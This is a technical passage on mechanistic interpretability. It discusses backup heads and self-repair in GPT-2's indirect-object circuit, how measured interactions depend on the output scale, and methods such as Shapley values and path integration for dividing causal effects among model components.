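When the name movers fail, L10H7 changes more than any other head, going from strongly harmful to slightly helpful. Wang and colleagues didn't label it as a backup.

### Backup heads that do not respond

Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers: L10H10, L10H6, L10H1 and L9H0. All four have a negative mediated interaction, as expected if they duplicated what the name movers do. But corrupting the three name movers barely affects L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, whose cross-component interactions with the group are −0.015, +0.017 and +0.009. Only L10H6 gains appreciably, by 0.10.

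L9H0 couldn't have responded to the name movers, because a head is only affected by components that come before it. Two of the name movers are in L9H0's own layer, where heads work in parallel, and the third is in the next layer.

How Wang and colleagues selected the backups helps explain the result. They looked for heads with a direct effect of at least 2% after the knockout, without requiring that effect to have grown. A weak name mover that was already active before the knockout would qualify. L10H10 fits this description, with a pure indirect effect of 0.481, the fourth highest in the model.

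The backup heads with the clearer responses are less like name movers. L10H2 attends equally to both names, while L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and normally lowers the score.

MLP1 and MLP2 also interact positively when GPT-2 completes a range of years. Ablating both lowers performance by 0.216 more than the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues obtained that figure by replacing the MLPs' activations with averages from prompts whose first year ended in 01. When they used activations from each prompt's own partner instead, the interaction was +0.194, so it doesn't depend on averaging. The earlier study of these MLPs did not ablate them together, so no independent result confirms that their functions overlap.

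### The circuit against everything else

Corrupting the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is clean. If the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, which is why corrupting the whole model lowers the logit difference less than corrupting the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the averages don't come from a few odd prompts.

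With only the circuit corrupted, the score is about 1.1 lower than on a three-name prompt, so the model favours "John". This may be because the other heads still process a prompt containing "John" twice and "Mary" once, and some of them favour the more frequent name when the circuit no longer counters it.

Wang and colleagues had already found signs of such an interaction. They compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. For most sets of heads the two scores stayed close, but when they searched for sets that produced large differences, they found some where the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

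They also reported a smaller effect for everything outside the circuit, 0.46 compared with 1.44. The difference probably comes from their method. They ablated with averages over three-name prompts and defined the circuit by head and position, so a head in the circuit at one position counted as outside it at others.

### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

When a component is ablated, later components often make up for part of its contribution. Researchers call this *self-repair*. They measure it by comparing the change in the answer's logit with the component's *direct contribution*, the amount its output adds to that logit without passing through later layers.

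*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced the output of an entire attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts. They expected the damage to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, because later layers would also lose an input. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than that.

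Later layers compensated for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70% of the loss. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in later layers' changes, and almost all of the compensation there came from the MLPs.

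McGrath and colleagues use a small model to distinguish the responses. Let y = x + f, where x normally equals u. If f = −x, f cancels x's contribution and y is always 0. If f is 0 while x is intact but becomes u when x changes, f replaces that contribution and y is always u. Setting x to 0 has no effect on y in either case.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined

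self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, including GPT-2, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

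Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual neurons. In one experiment on Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. These neurons had often been lowering the answer's logit before the ablation. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3. Their formula counts this as 0.7 of self-repair, although the later component has only stopped subtracting.

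They had the impression that previous token and induction heads don't undergo self-repair. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) complicates this for induction heads. In GPT-2 large, ablating the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour removed only 3.6% of the effect under study, while ablating the whole group of 184 heads they belong to removed more than 100%. Ablating random sets of the same kind removed 20% to 24%, so part of the larger effect is general damage. In the four models where the top five heads mattered by themselves, the effect of ablating them plus the effect of ablating the rest of their group was well over the effect of ablating the whole group.

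### Learned backup or a by-product?

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 had learned to back up its heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda identified a cause that involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the stream by its spread, S. If ablating a head reduces the spread to S′, all the remaining contributions grow by a factor of S/S′:

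change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the factor is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost, since no other component has changed its output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the factor was above 1 for 91% of tokens when the replacement activation came from other text, and for all of them when the replacement was zero.

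Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but describe this as a rough indication. The average covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and they clipped every value to between 0% and 100% because the raw fractions were extreme.

By a rough calculation, normalisation probably explains little of the interaction for L9H9. The clean logit difference is 3.56. If the head's direct contribution equals its pure indirect effect of 2.575, removing the head leaves 0.985. Normalisation would have to multiply that remainder by about 3.3 to reduce the loss to the observed 0.294. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head can shrink the stream by around 5%, which corresponds to a factor of only about 1.05. The final rescaling also cannot by itself make a harmful direct contribution helpful, because its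 factor is always positive.

The weakening of opposition is a better candidate, and recent studies of other models support it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, copy suppression fell almost to zero and backup heads contributed more. The study then kept the retrieval heads but cut their direct input to selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads did not contribute more. The two kinds of repair therefore have different triggers, and the backup heads apparently respond to something other than the loss of direct input.

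Opposition between components also exists in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output in five of the seven model families they studied. In one model the pattern was missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it is learned. Correction also grew with the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer would also weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain the IOI results.

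*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that researchers found backup name movers, the compensating layers of *The Hydra Effect*, and the erasing neurons all by ablating something and listing what changed. This method finds components that react to damage but does not show what they do in normal use. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats the reaction as useful information and argues that an account of a model with such reactions should include the components that become important only after others are removed.

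There is some evidence that backup heads have a normal use. Rushing and Nanda saw them move names in ordinary text. The heads also began to move names when given the stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal for the others that the job is done. Ablating the first head removes that signal, so a later head does the job instead. If so, the backup heads learned to move names during training, and their usefulness after damage is a side effect.

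McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors robustness, but they have no direct evidence for this. In the IOI measurements, some heads take over when others fail, and a larger change occurs in a head that stops opposing the answer. Both effects could occur even if training did not select for backup.

### What the sign of an interaction means

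A positive mediated interaction means that a component's effect on the score is higher (more positive or less negative) when its bypass is clean, and a negative one means that it is lower. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interactions, but L5H5 goes from almost no effect to a large benefit, while L10H7 goes from −1.61 to −1.25 and remains harmful. One therefore needs both effects, not just the sign of the interaction, to tell a component that depends on the rest of the model from one whose harm the rest of the model reduces.

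Cross-component interactions have the same limitation. A positive value in the table of paired effects means that corrupting one component raises the noising effect of the other. For L10H2, the increase represents extra help after the name movers fail, but for L10H7 with L8H6 corrupted, it represents reduced harm. A negative mediated interaction also doesn't establish redundancy with any particular component, as L10H10 and L10H1 show.

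The sign of an interaction is more useful for testing a proposed mechanism than for discovering one. If the S-inhibition heads read from the nine earlier heads, and both groups help the task, corrupting a head in one group should reduce the effect of a head in the other. All 36 pairs passed this test. If L10H10 stands in for missing name movers, its interaction with them should be positive, so the measured value of −0.015 is evidence against that claim.

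## Does the interaction depend on how the output is measured?

The interactions in the IOI circuit are differences in logits. Scoring the same runs in probabilities or odds would give interactions of different sizes, and sometimes of the opposite sign.

Suppose two components each add 1 to the log-odds of the right answer, whatever the other does. The odds are the probability of the right answer divided by that of the wrong one, and the log-odds are the logit difference under another name, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. Together the components add 2, so they don't interact on this scale. But adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, so the proportional changes in the odds are

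one component: e − 1 = 1.72

both components: e² − 1 = 6.39

apparent synergy: 6.39 − 1.72 − 1.72 = 2.95

The surplus is the product of the two single effects, because (1 + u)(1 + v) − 1 = u + v + uv.

When the output is measured as a probability, the same two components can interact positively, negatively or not at all, depending on the starting probability. The table assumes that only two answers are possible.

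| Starting log-odds | Neither | One | Both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | +7.8 points | −0.11 |
| −1 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0 | −0.24 |
| +1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | −7.8 points | −0.11 |

### Curvature in the scale

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the mediated interaction comes from curvature in the function that takes the residual stream to the output. It equals the function's average second derivative in two directions, the change in M and the change in the bypass. A curved scale adds curvature of its own. If f converts the old scale into the new one, the chain rule gives, for small changes,

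new interaction ≈ f′ × old interaction + f″ × (effect of M) × (effect of the bypass)

Here f′ is the slope of f and f″ is its curvature. If two components each add 0.1 to the log-odds, this formula predicts a surplus of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.010 in the proportional change of the odds, while the exact figure is 0.011.

Two effects that add on one scale will generally not add after a nonlinear transformation of that scale, unless one of them is zero. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) makes the same point about disease. If two exposures both affect the risk, they must interact in risk differences, risk ratios, or both. Finding an interaction on some unspecified scale therefore shows only that both exposures have an effect.

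### Interactions that a new scale can remove

*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some strictly increasing transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Such a transformation keeps scores in the same order.

VanderWeele and Knol give an example with invented cure rates for a drug in patients of two genotypes:

| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | 2% | 5% |
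| Second genotype | 4% | 10% |

The drug adds 3 points to the cure rate for the first genotype and 6 for the second, an interaction of 3 points. But it multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, so the interaction disappears when we take logarithms.

The interaction in the earlier worked example, Y = x + M + 2xM, is also removable. Since 2Y + 1 = (1 + 2x)(1 + 2M), the effects of x and M add exactly on the scale ln(2Y + 1). On this scale, the pure direct effect is 1.10 and the pure indirect effect is 0.51, which sum to the total effect of 1.61.

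When an effect changes sign, no increasing rescaling of the output can remove the interaction. Suppose M raises the score from 0 to 2 when the bypass is corrupted, but lowers it from 4 to 3 when the bypass is clean. For the effects to be additive on a scale f, f(3) − f(4) would have to equal f(2) − f(0), but for any increasing f the first difference is negative and the second is positive. VanderWeele and Knol call such reversals qualitative interactions. They cite a breast cancer trial in which treatment worked better without tamoxifen for patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels, and better with it for everyone else.

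For a single pair of prompts, the interaction is removable exactly when the pure and total indirect effects have the same sign and the pure and total direct effects also have the same sign, with zero counted as its own sign. The interaction for Pearl's patient is not removable, because the pure indirect effect is zero and the total indirect effect is not.

GPT-2 small also has interactions that no rescaling can remove. For example, corrupting the heads outside the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 on average when the circuit is clean, but raises it when the circuit is corrupted. This effect must reverse within many individual pairs, although an average can reverse without any single pair doing so. With the circuit corrupted, the logit difference rose on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. With the circuit clean, the confidence interval that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report implies a standard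 deviation of about 1.3 across pairs. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far to one side of its mean, the logit difference must then have fallen on more than half of the pairs. The effect therefore reverses on at least a third of all pairs.

Psychologists encountered the problem of removable interactions long before interpretability researchers studied transformers. They often measure the probability of a correct response to learn about something they cannot observe, such as memory. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that they must specify how this probability relates to the underlying quantity before they can interpret an interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, explain that two additive effects on memory can look like an interaction when the measure is nonlinear. Interpretability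 researchers have an easier task because they know exactly how a model converts logits into probabilities, but they still have to decide whether their question is about logits or probabilities.

### Are the neurons behind gender bias synergistic?

Vig and colleagues measured effects as proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, and the two additive components appeared synergistic on that scale. Replacing "nurse" with "man" has a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, on this scale. In log-odds, the same effect is about 4.5.

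They patched the neurons that represent the profession word, first one at a time and then all together, using prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The last column below is not in their paper.

| Model | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
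| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint effect is between 19 and 78 times the sum, and Vig and colleagues concluded that the neurons combine synergistically. But a large gap would appear even if the neurons' effects on the log-odds added. When a single neuron's effect is small, the proportional change in the odds is almost the same as the change in the log-odds (0.0100 compared with 0.00995, for example), so the sum of single effects is roughly the change in log-odds that the neurons would produce together if they didn't interact. The last column gives the joint effect as a change in log-odds, which is between 0.7 and 2.2 times the sum. For the smallest model, the joint effect is smaller than the sum.

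This check is rough because both columns are probably too high. The sum of proportional changes overstates the sum of changes in log-odds, since ln(1 + u) is never more than u. The sum also includes neurons from every layer, so it may count the same information more than once, as in any chain of components. The other column uses the logarithm of an average, which is at least as large as the average of the logarithms and can be much larger when a few prompts have very large effects. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues report a mean total effect of 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. If half the prompts had an effect of 129 and half had 15, the average would be 72 and ln(1 + 72) is 4.3, but the average of the two logarithms is only 3.8.

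These errors could hide a real synergy or produce a false one. Settling this would require computing ln(patched ratio / original ratio) for each prompt, both for every neuron separately and for all of them together, before averaging.

The choice of scale may also help explain why neurons looked synergistic in this study and attention heads didn't. The total effect in the main head experiment on GPT-2 small was only 0.25, and ln(1.25) is 0.22, so the two scales give nearly the same value.

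Vig and colleagues say their results are robust to the choice of metric. In an appendix, they repeat some of their analyses with three alternatives: a difference in normalised probabilities, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) and a log-ratio. These analyses cover the indirect effects of heads and neurons, and the total effects in the two datasets used for heads. They don't include the table of neuron sums, so the claim of robustness does not extend to synergy. Even repeating that table with the log-ratio would not show whether synergy depends on the metric, because their log-ratio takes the size of the largest change and ignores its direction. Summing it over neurons would count those that oppose a change as if they supported it.

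### Probability, log-probability or logit difference?

Most of the literature on activation patching favours the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. Log-probability has a similar problem near certainty, where it barely changes. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama 2, notes that going from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The same change raises the log-odds by 9.2. Components that work against an answer are also easy to miss when measuring probabilities, because an answer with an average logit and one with a very low logit may both have a probability near zero.

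The choice of output measure affects which parts of a model seem important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, while the model recalled facts about a subject. The effects at the subject's last token stood out more when measured in probability than in logit difference. The ratio used to measure how far they stood out was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference with one kind of corruption, and 1.74 and 0.77 when the subject was corrupted with random noise instead.

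Name mover L9H9 is an example closer to the question of additivity. The table uses a total effect of 3.68 logits for changing the prompt and assumes that the corrupted run starts at even odds. It converts the average scores of the four runs, so its values would not match an average of the converted scores.

| Scale | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Mediated interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
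| Logit difference | 3.386 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 3.680 |
| Probability, in points | 46.7 | 42.9 | −42.1 | 47.5 |
| Odds | 28.5 | 12.1 | −2.0 | 38.6 |

When the output is measured as a probability, L9H9 can restore 43 percentage points by itself, but removing it from the clean run lowers the probability of the right name by less than 1 point, because that name is already close to certain. The interaction shrinks to about 5% of the total effect when the output is measured in odds.

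Accuracy and other all-or-nothing scores distort interactions the most. For example, an answer might count as right when the log-odds are above zero. If the log-odds start at −1.5, the two components that each add 1 to the log-odds can make the answer right only together, so they look like an AND. If the log-odds start at −0.5, either component is enough, so the same pair looks like an OR. Such a score discards information, so effects that add in logits can look like an interaction that no rescaling could remove. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model, but consider accuracy reasonable for confirming results, since getting the answer right is sometimes what matters.

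When a task has several right answers, the score also depends on how their logits are combined. The year task uses a difference between two mean logits. The log-odds of giving any right answer is a different measure, and it can show an interaction even when the logits don't. Suppose there are two right answers and one wrong one, all with a logit of 0, and each of two components adds 2 to the logit of a different right answer. Each component alone raises the mean-logit score by 1, and both together raise it by 2. Each alone raises the log-odds by 1.43, but both together raise it by only 2.

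### Normalisation keeps logits from adding exactly

Logits have a special claim because components write into the residual stream by addition, and the last step from the stream to the logits is linear. But as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) cautions, a logit measures a component's additive contribution only if we ignore the final normalisation. The logit difference is really

(sum of contributions to the answer) / S

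where S, the spread of the stream, depends on every component.

Suppose a simplified stream contains 4 units unrelated to the answer, and M and the bypass each add 3 units in the direction of the right answer, at right angles to the rest. If we divide by the length of the stream, either contribution alone gives a score of 3/√(16 + 9) = 0.6, but both together give 6/√(16 + 36) = 0.83, which is less than the sum of 1.2. The interaction is −0.37, although neither component responds to the other. The interaction is much smaller when each component is a small part of the stream. With 20 unrelated units and contributions of 1 unit each, it is about 0.4% of the joint effect.

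Normalisation can also produce an interaction that isn't removable. Suppose M instead adds 3 units in a direction unrelated to the answer, while the bypass contributes either +3 or −3 towards it. M lengthens the stream and so moves the score closer to zero. With a bypass of +3, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.51, which harms the right answer, but with −3 it rises from −0.60 to −0.51, which helps it.

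Researchers could remove this source of interaction by holding the final S at its clean value in all four runs. Interactions from earlier layers' attention, MLPs and the normalisation before them would remain.

### Choosing a scale for the question

For questions about mechanism, the logit difference is the best default. If two heads write to the final stream without affecting each other, their contributions add, apart from the shared rescaling, so a large interaction in logits suggests that something in the network combines or responds to them. An interaction in probabilities may come only from the final conversion of logits to probabilities. *Forbidden Facts* also observes that in Bayesian reasoning a new piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability, so log-odds suit a model that accumulates independent evidence for an answer.

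A scale isn't worth using just because the effects add on it. *Interpretation of interaction* warns that taking the cube root of an outcome might remove an interaction, but the result would be hard to interpret unless the outcome was a volume. The effects of L9H9 and its bypass nearly add when the output is measured in odds, but GPT-2 doesn't compute by adding odds, and the negative name movers respond to the name movers however the output is measured.

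Practical questions often concern probabilities. VanderWeele and Knol describe a clinic with 100 doses of the drug in the cure-rate example. Giving them all to the first genotype would cure 3 additional patients, and giving them all to the second would cure 6. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, so the clinic can't use that ratio to choose between them. A developer who wants to reduce how often a model completes a sentence with a stereotype faces a similar decision. A patch that shifts the log-odds by 1 on every prompt changes the probability by 23 percentage points on some prompts and by 7 on others, and users see the change in probability.

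VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both scales, along with the original risks where possible. A patching study can do the equivalent by publishing the logits of the candidate answers in all four runs for each prompt pair. Readers could then compute the interaction in log-odds or in the relative probability of the candidates. They could not do this from average effects alone, as the table of neuron sums illustrates.

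## How can the total be divided among components when their effects do not add?

In the worked example, where M = 1 + x and Y = x + M + 2xM, the total effect of 6 consists of a pure direct effect of 3, a pure indirect effect of 1 and a mediated interaction of 2. How much of the 6 is due to M depends on how the interaction is divided, since it occurs only when M and its bypass change together. M can be assigned all, none or half of it, and the two shares sum to 6 in each case. The results of the four runs are consistent with all three choices. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes the choice between all and none as "somewhat arbitrary" in many contexts.

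Epidemiologists have the same problem with attributable fractions. The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. Untreated phenylketonuria, for instance, damages the brains of children who inherit a faulty gene and eat a normal diet, which contains the amino acid phenylalanine. A working gene or a special diet would prevent the damage, so about 100% of cases are attributable to the gene and about 100% to the diet. In Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model of causation, a disease occurs when a complete set of component causes is present, and removing any one of them prevents it, so the fractions can sum to far more than 100%. Each fraction is correct about prevention, but they aren't portions of one total. Similarly, the noising effects of two heads in an AND sum to twice the total effect.

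One could rescale the effects until they sum to 100%. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticizes earlier work for expressing the pure effect of each path as a share of the sum of all the pure effects, because that sum is generally not the total effect. In the worked example, rescaling the pure effects of 3 and 1 gives 75% and 25%, while rescaling the total direct and indirect effects of 5 and 3 gives 62.5% and 37.5%. Rescaling hides the interaction without explaining it, and it fails for an AND under denoising because both single effects are zero.

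### Crediting components in order

Patching components cumulatively gives credits that always add up. The researcher chooses an order, corrupts the first component in the clean run, then corrupts the next one as well, and so on, crediting each component with the extra drop it causes. If N(S) is the output with every component in S corrupted, then for A followed by B

[N(∅) − N(A)] + [N(A) − N(A, B)] = N(∅) − N(A, B)

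The credits sum to the joint effect because N(A) cancels. For n components this takes one clean run and n patched runs.

The drawback is that the credits depend on the order, as they do for the two early MLPs in the year task:

| Order | Credit to MLP1 | Credit to MLP2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1, then MLP2 | 0.374 | 0.733 | 1.107 |
| MLP2, then MLP1 | 0.590 | 0.517 | 1.107 |

Each MLP gets 0.216 more when it comes last, which is their cross-component interaction. Following the order of the layers favors some components over others. In the linear chain x → h₁ → h₂ → y, it credits h₁ with the whole effect of 6 and h₂ with nothing, while the reverse order credits h₂ with the whole effect. Layer order also doesn't determine an order for heads in the same layer.

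*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts the ways to divide a total effect when one mediator affects another. In its example, heavy drinking may affect blood pressure through body mass index, through a liver enzyme, through body mass index and then the enzyme, or through neither. The effect along each of these four paths has eight versions, because each of the other three paths can carry either the drinking or the non-drinking value. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose one version for each path, and in 24 of them the four effects sum to the total effect.

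These 24 divisions correspond to the 4! orders in which one could switch the four paths from non-drinking to drinking. If neither mediator affected the other, there would be three paths and six divisions. A single mediator allows two divisions, one through the noising run and one through the denoising run. With n mediators in sequence there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! divisions, so three mediators allow 40,320.

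Some of the versions require body mass index to have two values at once, one for its effect on blood pressure and another for its effect on the enzyme. Data on people can't determine these versions without an assumption about how the two values are related. In a network, path patching can send different values of one activation to different later components, so a researcher can measure every version. But measuring all of them doesn't show which of the 24 divisions to use. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* suggests that, if one mediator matters most, researchers consider only the six divisions that contain its pure effect.

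### The average over all orders

Averaging each component's contribution over every order avoids having to choose one order. This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group of cooperating players. Here the players are components, and the gain of a set S is its joint noising effect, N(∅) − N(S).

The expansion over sets, in which each set T of two or more components adds an interaction xINT(T), shows what each component receives. When M joins the components that are already corrupted, it adds its single effect and the interaction of every T that contains M and whose other members are already there. M therefore gets the credit for xINT(T) only in orders where it comes last among the members of T. In a random order, each member is equally likely to come last, so this happens with probability 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of members.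 Hence

Shapley value of M = single effect of M + Σ xINT(T)/|T|, over every T with two or more members that contains M

Each component gets its single effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For the two MLPs, the interaction of 0.216 splits into two shares of 0.108, so MLP1 gets 0.482 and MLP2 gets 0.625.

The same calculation works for a component and its bypass if we treat them as the two players and measure effects from the corrupted run. Each gets its own effect plus half of the mediated interaction. In the worked example, M gets 1 + 1 = 2 and the bypass gets 3 + 1 = 4. M's share is also the average of its pure and total indirect effects, (1 + 3)/2. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs only flips the signs of the shares, to −2 and −4, so their sizes don't depend on which prompt is the baseline.

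*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* reaches the same rule without naming Shapley. To summarise its 24 divisions, it averages the eight versions of each path's effect, weighting the version where all other paths are off by 1/4, the one where all are on by 1/4, and each of the other six by 1/12. These are the Shapley weights for four players. With one mediator, the averages describe what a particular randomised experiment would find, but the paper reports no similarly intuitive interpretation for two or more. It recommends reporting the variance of the versions alongside their average.

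The best argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule to satisfy four conditions:

- The shares sum to the joint effect.
- Components that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- A component that never makes any difference gets nothing.
- When the score is a sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

These are conditions on how to divide a total, however, and a division that satisfies all of them can still conceal how the network works. Each of the following networks has two components and a total effect of 1:

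| Structure | Noising effects | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | ½ and ½ | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| AND | 1 and 1 | −1 | ½ and ½ |
| OR | 0 and 0 | +1 | ½ and ½ |
| Chain with weights of 1 | 1 and 1 | −1 | ½ and ½ |

The Shapley values are the same in all four networks, but disabling one component removes half of the effect in the additive network, all of it in the AND or the chain, and none of it in the OR.

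They also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. Suppose one of the two heads in the AND works only if two neurons are both intact. If we count that head as one component, each head gets ½. If we count its two neurons separately, the AND has three components, and each gets ⅓. The other head's share falls from ½ to ⅓, although the network has not changed.

Even after averaging, the shares can still depend on whether we use noising or denoising. In the circuit that completes "Nobel Peace", noising gives the head and the neuron ½ each, while denoising gives the neuron 1 and the head 0, because only the neuron can restore the effect.

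If the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is one player and the other 118 heads are the second, each gets half of their interaction of −2.52, or −1.26. The circuit's share is then 4.75 − 1.26 = 3.49, and the other heads' share is 1.44 − 1.26 = 0.18. The second share is small because it averages two larger, opposite effects: a benefit of 1.44 when the circuit is clean and a harm of 1.08 when it is corrupted.

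Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 subsets, which would take almost 19 hours for one prompt pair at a thousand runs per second, and more than two years for 1,000 pairs. For all 144 heads, the number of subsets has 44 digits. Sampling random orders takes much less computation, since one order needs about 26 patched runs and gives one credit for each head. If a head's credit has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits across orders, a thousand orders estimate its Shapley value with a standard error of about 0.016. The objections above also apply to Shapley values estimated this way.

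### Small steps along a path

Another approach changes the input gradually and divides the effect of each small step. Kawakami and Tian developed it in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) in response to an apparent paradox. Suppose smoking (x) raises blood pressure (M), with M = x, and the severity of heart disease is Y = xM. Under Pearl's two-part formula, the effect of going from x = 0 to x = 1 is entirely indirect, but the effect of going back from 1 to 0 is entirely direct.

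Kawakami and Tian want direct and indirect effects that keep their size but change sign when the change of input is reversed. They also want the effects over adjacent intervals to add up, so that the direct effects of going from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to the direct effect of going from 0 to 2. The half-and-half split, which they also define, has the first property but not the second.

Their solution is to calculate two rates at each value of x. The direct rate is how fast Y changes with x while M stays at its current value, and the indirect rate is how fast Y changes through M while the direct input stays at x. In the worked example,

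direct rate = 1 + 2M = 3 + 2x

indirect rate = 1 + 2x

Integrating from x = 0 to x = 1 gives a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 2. Kawakami and Tian prove that such integrals sum to the total effect and have both properties they want, provided the input is continuous and the average outputs vary smoothly with it. The integrals sum to the total effect because the two rates add up to the rate of change of Y at every point.

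In this example, path integration gives the same answer as splitting the interaction in half, but the two methods can differ. If M = x and Y = x²M, raising x from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1 on Y. Splitting the interaction in half gives ½ to each route, while path integration gives ⅔ to the direct route and ⅓ to the indirect one, because the formula for Y contains the square of x but only the first power of M.

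The result is more troubling when the input goes from −1 to 1 in the same model. The total effect is 2. Since x² is 1 at both ends, changing the direct input does nothing whether M is −1 or 1, and changing M accounts for the whole effect whether x is −1 or 1. The mediated interaction is zero, so there is no interaction to divide. Path integration nevertheless assigns 4/3 to the direct route and 2/3 to M. Kawakami and Tian consider this an improvement, because a purely indirect effect from −1 to 1 doesn't match the effects over the two halves of the interval. Their argument is reasonable for cigarettes, since people do smoke intermediate amounts. But when we compare two prompts, path integration lets intermediate inputs change the answer, even though the comparison isn't about them.

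Prompts also have no obvious intermediate values, since no word is halfway between "Mary" and "Alice". A researcher could instead move the vectors that represent the tokens in a straight line from their corrupted to their clean values. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that standard transformer operations, such as softmax and layer normalisation, are smooth, so the rates would exist along this line. However, most points on the line would not correspond to any text, and a different route between the same two prompts could divide the total differently. The method also takes many more runs than the half-and-half split, because it needs both rates at enough points to approximate the integrals.

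### Leaving the interaction undivided

A study can also report the interaction separately. For one component, the simplest way is to publish the pure and total indirect effects side by side, which takes the same four runs as the half-and-half split and preserves more information. For example, name mover L9H6 and backup head L10H10 have nearly the same average of pure and total effects, 0.31 and 0.30. But L9H6 has an effect of +1.085 under denoising and −0.473 under noising, while L10H10 helps in both cases, with effects of +0.481 and +0.113.

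For two mediators, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* keeps every interaction as a separate term. If neither mediator affects the other, the total effect has ten parts:

- one controlled direct effect
- three reference interactions
- two pure indirect effects
- three two-way interactions, one for each pair among the input and the two mediators
- one three-way interaction

Setting the reference values to the corrupted activations removes the reference interactions and leaves seven parts. With n parallel components and a bypass, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 parts, so as n grows there are soon too many to read or measure.

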